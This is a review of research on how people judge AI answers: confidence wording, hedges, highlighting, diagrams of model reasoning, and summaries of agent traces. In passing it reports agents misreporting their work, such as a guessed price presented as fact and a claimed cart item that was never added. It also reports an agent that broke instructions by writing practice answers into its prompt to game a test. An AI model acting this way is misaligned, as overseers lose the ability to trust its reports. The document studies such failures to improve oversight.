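A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers can use these probabilities to estimate the model's internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For an open question, they can ask the model whether its own answer is true and measure the probability it gives to "true".

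A model's wording may not match the probability it gives an answer. It can give C a probability of only 46% and still write a confident paragraph in favour of C. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) argues that training on human ratings can encourage such confident wording by penalising expressions of uncertainty.

A percentage that the model writes in its answer is also generated text, and may differ from the internal probability. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1 chose puzzle pieces from a person's descriptions and was correct 53% of the time. Its internal probabilities averaged 97%, but the probabilities it stated when asked averaged 55%, much closer to its actual accuracy. Earlier research on other tasks had found stated confidence less accurate than internal confidence, so a developer has to check both.

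Small changes in wording strongly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% that began "I'm quite sure it's", though these two phrases mean nearly the same thing. These comparisons are rough, because the reported percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase.

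### Longer answers and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. They showed 301 people answers from three early models, with 40 questions per person. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal probability.

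Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% or 60% of the time. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

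On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, which the researchers sampled across the whole range of model confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly, and people used to better answers would expect more. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

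A second experiment varied the wording and length of the answers. Some answers gave only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of nine words. Others added a short or long explanation, and the long ones from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words. People were more confident in longer answers but no better at judging them. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only the phrase.

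Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as those for "I am not sure" when the internal probability was low. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since nobody used a system that chose its wording this way. More accurate confidence might also have done little to improve readers' own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overrode it they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

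### Accepting less and judging better

Icon displays may have made doctors readier to stop any trial, good reason or not. In the same way, a cue that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones. Suppose a person reviews 100 answers, of which 50 are right and 50 are wrong:

| | Right answers accepted / rejected | Wrong answers accepted / rejected | Correct decisions |
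|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 40 / 10 | 30 / 20 | 60 |
| Cue that lowers trust in general | 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 60 |
| Cue that improves discrimination | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 80 |

With the general cue, over-reliance falls and under-reliance rises by the same amount, so the number of correct decisions stays at 60. With the last cue, the person becomes better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination).

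The general cue does no harm here only because half the answers are right. At the same acceptance rates, it would cut correct decisions from 72 to 60 if 80 of the 100 answers were right, and raise them from 48 to 60 if only 20 were. Any cue that discourages people from accepting answers can therefore look helpful in an experiment with an unusually unreliable AI.

### Hedges placed at random

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web. Two groups saw a hedge on a randomly chosen half of the answers.

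| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy, while impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak.

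The hedges were random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong, and the gain probably came from extra checking. People who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), which suggests the hedges made them more careful throughout.

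In an exploratory analysis that separated right answers from wrong ones, a first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers from 92% to 89% and of wrong answers from 56% to 48%. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance by similar amounts for both, from 95% to 83% for right answers and from 67% to 52% for wrong ones.

Even people who saw first-person hedges were no more accurate than people who had no AI, and they took longer. They got more questions right than the other two groups with AI but were the least willing to use the system, which is another gap between preference and performance.

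### Coloured passages

A hedge at the start of an answer casts doubt on the whole answer, while colour can direct the reader to one doubtful claim. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, tested this with people choosing between pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. In a first experiment, with 90 people, those using a search tool built on GPT-3.5 worked faster than those using an ordinary search engine. They were about as accurate when the tool's information was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. For one car, for instance, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

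In the second experiment, some users saw highlights colour-coded by the tool's confidence. They noticed wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions, but most other measures hardly changed. The task suited highlighting because the doubtful item was often a single number that a user could look up again.

Spatharioti and colleagues adapted the method from *Generation probabilities are not enough*, a study by Vasconcelos and others of code written by a language model. The main difficulty is that a token's probability can be a poor guide to whether it is correct. A model may give a variable name a low probability just because several names would do, such as "total" or "amount". It may also give a high probability to a common operation that is wrong in that particular program. Colouring the least probable tokens would then draw the programmer's attention to the harmless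 name and away from the bug. It might be more useful to mark the code that the programmer is likely to change.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no benefit from colouring words by their probability. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from a model that was right on four. With coloured words, people accepted 89% of the right answers, up from 83% with no uncertainty display, and 57% of the wrong ones, up from 52%. Both rates rose by similar amounts, so people seem to have trusted the model more in general. Accuracy stayed at about 65%. Perhaps people took the many uncoloured words as a sign that most of the answer was sound.

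A single percentage for the whole answer didn't significantly change agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. The percentage was the model's written estimate, while the colours came from its token probabilities, so comparing the two displays doesn't separate the effect of format from the effect of the underlying information.

Highlights can also make reviewers more consistent without making them more accurate. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (Coscia, Duwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts agreed more often about which answers were best when possible problems were highlighted in answers written for students. This agreement doesn't show that their judgments were more accurate, because experts who all follow the same misplaced highlight will also agree.

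### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much the placement of hedges matters. Their 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person described puzzle pieces to GPT-4.1, which had to pick them out and place them. Participants saw the target pattern, but most could not see the board. They decided whether to accept each move or step in. The model had chosen the right piece in only 36% of these moves.

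| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% | 1 point |
| A precise description of the chosen piece added | 79% | 57% | 22 points |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 points |
| Description, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

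With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The model often just repeated the person's vague description. Messages that named the piece the model had chosen prevented many errors without preventing right moves, because participants could compare the description with the target. A developer can make this change without estimating uncertainty.

Hedges on wrong moves helped further, but the researchers used the true answers to place them, which a real system can't do. When they instead placed the hedges according to the model's stated uncertainty, 29 fell on wrong moves and 13 on right ones. The share on wrong moves was therefore 69%, barely more than the 64% expected from random placement. Acceptance of the right moves that received a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves without one rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took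 the missing hedge as a sign of confidence. Overall, people seemed to tell right moves from wrong ones less well than with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result is compatible with the more favorable one from Steyvers and colleagues. Their models' internal confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about three times in four, so wording based on it could help readers tell them apart. For these puzzle moves, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong. Part of the reason is that similar-looking pieces greatly increased the model's errors but hardly changed its stated uncertainty. It tended to choose a lookalike almost as confidently as the right piece. Newer models had the same weakness.

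Accuracy was so low that, by a rough calculation from these figures, someone who rejected every move would have been right 64% of the time. Only participants who saw the board or the perfectly placed hedges did better.

### Explaining the doubt

A system could also explain why it is uncertain. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy needed to build it. One group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. Another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read no explanation. Everyone saw a certainty percentage and could open two evidence documents. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

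| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Some people found the uncertainty explanations contradictory because a single explanation could list reasons for both higher and lower certainty.

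The percentage affected people, who used 63% of verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. But the researchers deliberately balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts, so the percentage could not help people tell them apart. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would do with a system that is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

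People who saw no explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups). The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, apparently without making decisions worse, though that may depend on the evidence being one click away. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

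### Confidence among experienced players

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players, who had more knowledge of their own and a reason to win. The players teamed up with 16 AI agents in two tournaments. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and made a final choice.

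Teams with AI did better than either people or AI alone, but when the team and the AI gave different answers, choosing by the AI's confidence did about as well as chance. For example, when asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. An AI's agreement could also mislead a team. When one AI teammate supported a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time.

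Players could judge the agents by their record instead. On another type of question, agents could answer without asking, and teams could mute them. Recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted an agent. The researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of mutings came later than ideal. An overseer may likewise have to see several harmful mistakes before learning how often a system is right.

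Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But the features that made people trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a right answer, such as coherent reasoning.

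## A language model's reasoning shown as a diagram or as text

A language model can give a rationale, or set of reasons, for its answer. Most rationales are prose, which presents reasons one after another even when several support the same point or rule out different answers. A diagram can show these connections directly. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diagrams help people judge when to follow the reasoning.

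### Turning a rationale into an argument map

Their prototype, also called Graphionale, displays a rationale as an argument map, in which boxes contain statements and each arrow marks either support for a statement or an objection to it. Premises are the starting facts, sub-conclusions follow from them, and the final conclusion gives the answer.

Suppose a puzzle asks when Maya could have gone swimming, given that she was at the library from 9 to 11 and at the gym from 11 to 1, and that the pool closes at 3. A simplified map might look like this:

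```
Maya: at library 9-11  --objection-->  swim 9-11  --objection-->  |
Maya: at gym 11-1      --objection-->  swim 11-1  --objection-->  |  Answer: 1-3
Maya: free 1-3         --support---->  swim 1-3   --support---->  |
```

The middle column lists the possible answers. The facts rule out two of them, and these two count as objections because the conclusion would be wrong if either were right.

For each map, the researchers gave the language model GPT-5.4 a question and an answer, and some of the answers were wrong. The model built the map and then shortened the statements, where possible to a subject, a relation and an object. Readers could hover over a box for the full sentence and collapse branches they didn't need. In an earlier design study with ten people, some complained that boxes full of sentences felt like "reading the text again".

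GPT-5.4 wrote the text version by turning the same map into prose with headings and bullet points. Because both versions contained the same reasoning, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of format. They still differed in how much was visible at once, because diagram readers had to hover to see details that the text showed in full.

In 60 maps defending wrong answers, Wang and colleagues found missing evidence in 17%, false or invented evidence in 43%, and false conclusions drawn from sound evidence in 50%. Leaving out the gym when arguing that Maya swam from 11 to 1 would be an example of missing evidence. Because the researchers chose the answers, these rationales don't record how a model reached its own answer. The experiment tests whether people can spot a bad argument, which is only part of judging a model's reasoning.

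### The experiment

The 204 participants worked on either verbal or visual puzzles and saw either diagrams or text. The verbal puzzles involved finding when someone was free, putting seven objects in order, or tracking seven objects as people swapped them. In the visual puzzles, participants chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes that followed a pattern.

Each participant did 15 puzzles, 5 easy and 10 hard. For each one, they answered, read the rationale and then gave a final answer. The rationale supported a wrong answer in 5 of the puzzles, 1 easy and 4 hard. The prototype lets users switch between the diagram and the text, but each participant had only one format, so the results don't show whether switching helps.

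| Effect of diagrams compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong reasoning (over-reliance) | −14 points | +11 points* |
| Rejecting right reasoning (under-reliance) | +3 points* | +19 points |
| Giving the right answer when the AI was wrong (error correction) | +13 points | −23 points |
| Appropriate reliance on all puzzles | +3 points* | −17 points |

The starred figures follow from the paper's other results, and Wang and colleagues do not report these differences as statistically significant.

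The format that worked better on verbal puzzles worked worse on visual ones, and the evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit. On visual puzzles, chance would produce differences as large as the three unstarred ones less than 0.1% of the time. On verbal puzzles, chance would produce reductions in error as large as those observed about 3% and 4% of the time, and appropriate reliance as a whole did not clearly improve.

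The benefit of diagrams on verbal puzzles depends on how often the AI is wrong, as with any cue that makes people accept fewer answers. In the experiment, a third of the answers were wrong. If an overseer reviewed 100 answers and only 10 were wrong, then at the rates in the table, diagrams would prevent the overseer from accepting one or two wrong answers but cause them to reject two or three correct ones. The number of correct answers rejected is uncertain, but diagrams may be worthwhile only where errors are common or accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

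Wang and colleagues found the clearest gains on hard verbal puzzles, where diagrams reduced over-reliance by 20 points and raised error correction by 18. They conclude that diagrams bring no such gain on easy ones, but their reported averages imply that over-reliance fell by 9 points there too. Each participant saw only one easy puzzle with wrong reasoning, so a real effect of that size would be hard to detect.

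Wang and colleagues suggest that, on visual puzzles, the diagrams made flawed reasoning look more credible than it was. Their data support this only weakly, because the increase in over-reliance was not significant. The clearer harm was that people rejected more of the correct reasoning, which would not happen if the diagrams were merely too persuasive.

### Ratings that point the other way

Afterwards, participants rated their experience on seven-point scales. On verbal puzzles, those with diagrams gave lower ratings than those with text for satisfaction (by 0.8 points), usability (0.7) and how much they had learned (0.8). On visual puzzles, those with diagrams gave higher ratings for satisfaction (0.7), engagement (1.0) and helpfulness (0.7). Participants found diagrams more demanding than text on both kinds of puzzle. Eight of the 18 comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce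 about one, so the overall pattern is probably real, though some individual differences may not be.

Diagrams may have been unpopular on verbal puzzles partly because they exposed the AI's mistakes. About 23% of people who used diagrams on verbal puzzles linked their confidence in the design to the AI's accuracy, compared with 6% on visual puzzles. One person wrote, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic".

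If people choose the format they find more satisfying, then based on these ratings they would probably pick text for verbal puzzles and diagrams for visual ones, which is the worse choice in both cases. This is an inference, because no participant compared the formats or chose between them.

People can also say they prefer one format but rate another more highly after using it. Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, first interviewed 12 people about a diagram that explained a book recommendation by linking readers to books they had rated. They then compared an improved diagram with a written explanation and a chart of how much each factor had counted. People said they preferred diagrams, but they gave the text higher ratings in use and understood the recommendations better with it. An organisation that asks its staff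 which format they want might therefore get a different answer before a trial than after one.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the written explanations that helped most with law school test questions also received the best ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. Even so, people recovered from only 47.5% of the AI's mistakes. The study had no diagrams, so it can't show whether people would have done better with them.

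### Differences between readers

Before the puzzles, participants answered four questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. On verbal puzzles, diagrams cut over-reliance by almost 20 points among participants who scored in the upper half of the scale, but made no reliable difference among the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that a diagram helps only people willing to make the effort to examine it.

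Their other results suggest a less favourable interpretation, that diagrams may simply have made people with a higher need for cognition more sceptical. Across both kinds of puzzle, for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, diagrams reduced over-reliance by about 14 more points but also increased rejections of right reasoning by about 7 more points. There were twice as many right rationales as wrong ones, so these effects cancel out, and need for cognition did not significantly influence how diagrams affected appropriate reliance.

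Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, also found that format affected some readers more than others. Their participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. The explanation showed how much each fact had counted, either as text or as a bar chart. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer this often:

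| Explanation and reader | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 77% | 73% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51% | 37% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53% | 59% |

Text strongly persuaded people without experience, whether or not the AI was right. Experienced people used text more selectively, but with the bar chart they switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues explored these patterns after the fact and did not test the differences between the groups, so the patterns need further research.

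Many participants may hardly have read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. A diagram can't help people find a mistake in the reasoning if they look only at the conclusion.

### Why diagrams failed on the visual puzzles

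Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the diagram and the puzzle, an explanation similar to the theory of cognitive fit. In a verbal puzzle, the reader can check the step in each box against the question. In a visual puzzle, a box might state that the sizes of the left-hand shapes cycle through medium, small and large, so the reader has to find those shapes in the grid and remember them while following the arrows. Several participants asked for highlights on the puzzle itself.

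This account explains why an abstract diagram is a poor guide to a picture, but not why the diagram was worse than text, which described the same shapes in words. About 27% of people who were given text also asked for marks on the images. Wang and colleagues had expected diagrams to help less on visual puzzles, but not to do harm, so they came up with part of their explanation after seeing the result.

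Time may partly explain this result. People with diagrams spent 28 seconds on each visual puzzle, compared with 37 for people with text, but the two groups spent similar times on verbal puzzles. The diagrams' short labels may have made people feel they understood the pattern before they had checked it. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the full sentences or by making both spend the same time.

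The AI's mistakes also differed between the two kinds of puzzle. In word puzzles, it most often drew a false conclusion from true facts, and the arrows in a diagram draw attention to that step. In picture puzzles, it more often misdescribed the shapes, which readers can catch only by checking the grid. The benefit of diagrams might depend as much on where the error is as on whether the puzzle uses words or pictures. This could explain why people corrected fewer errors, but not why they rejected more correct reasoning.

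A medical experiment supports the participants' request for marks on the image. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students review an AI's findings on chest X-rays. The findings were explained in text, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, or with both. When the AI was wrong, people were 6 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7 points less accurate than with both. Yet on average they ranked text as the best format and heat maps as the worst.

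The combination worked best when correct findings came with sound explanations and wrong findings with poor ones. Averaged over all cases, the formats did not differ significantly. The heat map and the text also contained different information, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of format as well as Graphionale does.

### Other diagrams of reasoning

In a test with school maths problems, diagrams worked well and users liked them. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students each checked ten solutions, judging whether each one was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

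| Format | Right or wrong judged correctly | Wrong step found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on the first measure, more than any group averaged. The second measure is more informative because it requires students to find the mistake. All three interactive formats beat plain text on the second measure, but they did not differ significantly from each other on the first. The interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and coloured variables, so much of the gain may have come from these aids.

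The comparison text may explain why these students liked the diagram and Wang and colleagues' participants did not, at least on verbal puzzles. Zhou and colleagues compared the diagram with ordinary paragraphs, a worse alternative than the text with headings and bullet points that Wang and colleagues used.

In research on formal logic, people have preferred one format over another without performing better with it. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, compared proofs drawn as trees with the same proofs as text. In its largest comparison, 173 people ranked trees as easier to understand but did no better with them. The questions were so hard that people averaged 2.4 points out of 12, which left little room for either format to help. *STL* (2023) found that people who checked formal specifications tended to prefer text to trees and formulas, again with no significant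 difference in performance.

### Beyond short puzzles

Graphionale tested one style of diagram on puzzles that had a single right answer and contained every fact needed to find it. In practice, overseers may not know whether a premise is true, and may have to weigh reasons that don't lead to a definite answer. An argument map can show what the conclusion depends on, but overseers still need a way to check it.

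Diagrams might be more useful for longer reasoning. Some models write out a reasoning trace, which can run to more than a hundred steps and include dead ends and corrections. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws the links between these steps, and 16 people who tried it found it helpful. But the tool also automatically checks the steps and flags suspected errors, which may have helped more than the diagrams did. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025) said diagrams of such traces took less effort to follow than the raw text, whereas Graphionale's users found diagrams more demanding. The length of the traces could explain the difference, since a short list of reasons is easy to read without a diagram. Flowcharts of an AI agent's actions differ from these diagrams because they show the order of events rather than the support for a conclusion.

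## Reviewing what an AI agent did: full logs, summaries and checklists

An AI agent can search websites, fill a shopping cart or change code over many steps without help. Its user often does something else in the meantime, then has to decide whether to accept the result. The main evidence is the agent trace, which records the agent's steps, comments and screenshots.

### What a trace contains

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied traces from Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser. Each trace contains the agent's plan, a line of text for each action, a summary of each group of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer. The screenshots record what was on the screen, but the agent writes the text and can get it wrong. In one run, the text listed three items as added to a pizza order, and the user believed it,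 although the cart held only two.

Most of an agent's trace is irrelevant to checking its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents. The runs averaged about 12 steps, and only about 3 of those contained information a person would need in order to check the answer. In the others, the agent loaded home pages, scrolled, or followed unproductive searches. A summary can omit these steps, but it can also omit the one that went wrong.

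### One guessed price

In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

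The most common reason was that the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. This happened in six attempts. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Part of such a log might look like this, with invented prices:

```
Step 6   Open the ticket page
Step 7   Adult ticket: $40
Step 8   Youth price not found, assume $30
Step 9   Four visits: 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) = $440
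Step 10  Annual passes: $300
Answer   The family would save $140
```

If a youth ticket really costs $25, the family would save only $120. The plan is sensible and the arithmetic is right, so the only sign of a problem is half a line in step 8.

Other assumptions also affected the answer. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and only two people noticed. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. A better display could have shown that there was a choice, but only the user knows when the family plans to go.

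### Three ways to shorten a log

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries. Applied to the invented run, they would look roughly like this:

| Format | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Flowchart | Find ticket prices → Find pass prices → Calculate the saving → $140 |
| Cited text | "Four visits cost $440 and passes cost $300, so the family saves $140", with links to screenshots |
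| Checklist | Requirements: four visits ✓, two adults and two children ✓, youth price found ✗. Assumptions: a youth ticket costs $30, the family lives outside Washington State |

The flowchart shows the process, the checklist compares the outcome with the user's request, and the cited text does some of both. Twelve people judged three finished tasks in each format, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. They could also consult the full log, which stayed on the screen.

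| Format | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time | Times people consulted the full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds | 4 |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds | 2 |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds | 8 |

People did best with the checklist, but they spent over two minutes longer on each task and went back to the log more often. One person complained that with the checklist the "context is very torn apart". The checklist may have helped partly because it left people unsure enough to look further.

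The evidence for any ranking of the formats is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, and a gap as large as the one between 9 and 15 would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. Each format also had its own tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. The marking differed too, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other formats.

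Participants ranked the three summaries and the full log by preference, and on average the checklist came first and the log last. But when eight of them ranked the formats by how well they supported checking, the log came first. They apparently valued its detail but didn't enjoy reading it. Among the summaries, both rankings put the checklist first and the flowchart last. Accuracy followed the same order, so there was no preference-performance gap between the summaries in this study. Individual preferences varied widely, and each of the four formats was somebody's favourite.

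### Why a reasonable process persuades people

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". Others said there was supporting evidence, although some had not looked at all of it.

Reviewing the agent's process catches some mistakes. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a hike had children. But it works best when a step is missing from the plan. In the aquarium example, the box "Find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or made it up.

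Suppose an agent is right in 70 of 100 runs, and its process looks reasonable in 63 of the 70 right runs and 21 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 84 runs that look reasonable, 63 are right, or 75%, so a reasonable-looking process should raise a reviewer's confidence only from 70% to 75%. A reviewer who treats it as proof that the answer is right will accept 21 wrong answers.

A good check would give a different result if the answer were wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested whether people make such checks when reviewing code in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Their 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden error. The code still passed the automatic tests, but participants knew these covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an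 equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

In 65 of 71 cases, people did more checking than the study required, but they fixed only 28 of the errors. In 23 cases their checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it. In 79% of the cases where people missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A record of how much a reviewer checked, or how sure the reviewer felt, would therefore be weak evidence of whether the work was right.

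### A checklist linked to the full log

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the checklist with the log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was uncertain, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Reviewers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard log. Half of the answers were wrong.

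The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, slightly reduced to correct for small samples. For example, people who caught an error took 270.8 seconds on average with the standard log and 229.6 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds:

(229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction

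By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The minus sign here means less time.

| Measure | Standard log | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

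People made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the standard log. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from accepting two right answers that people rejected with the standard log.

With so few participants, the intervals are wide enough to include no saving in time and either a sizeable gain or a sizeable loss in accuracy. The rise in confidence is the clearest of the three results, but its interval only just excludes zero. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

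The green ticks may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, ticking each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when it had not. One participant said of the system, "It just seems like it's 100% confident". The extra controls may also have contributed, since filters made the student investors more confident in their answers but not more accurate.

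### Finding facts and finding mistakes

Other new interfaces have produced larger gains, but mostly on different questions. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared their display, *AgentGUI*, with an existing dashboard that contained the same kinds of information. AgentGUI lets users switch between an activity feed, a timeline, a technical log and a list of commands. Eight people looked up facts about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard.

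Both differences were statistically significant, but a single score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average accuracy, which would otherwise be about 84%. People taking the quiz were also told where to look, whereas an overseer reading a real trace has to find problems without that help. In one of the recorded runs, for example, the agent had broken its instructions by writing the answers to practice questions into its prompt. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test.

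In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's actions as a chain of icons, with failed actions in red. Clicking an icon opens the full record of that action. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what the agent had done, where it had failed and why. With VibeTrace, they were right 95% of the time, compared with 76% with the original text log, and took less than half as long.

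These questions are closer to real oversight, but the red icons mark failures that the computer has already detected, such as a rejected command, and a guessed ticket price doesn't trigger one. The developers also compared a whole system with a plain log, so the colours, the layout and the links could each have contributed to the gain.

Zhang and colleagues built a display for checking answers from web agents. It selects the pages the agent relied on, highlights the evidence and restores the agent's search filters. Users can see all the pages in a grid, go through them in order or enlarge one. In the experiment, 14 people reviewed eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted the answers they believed were right. The comparison interface had ordinary source links, and both included the step-by-step log.

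| Study | What people had to do | Time with old → new display | Correct with old → new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Look up facts in the trace | 145 → 90 seconds | 80% → 93% |
| Yan and colleagues | Say what happened, and where and why it failed | 100 → 44 seconds | 76% → 95% |
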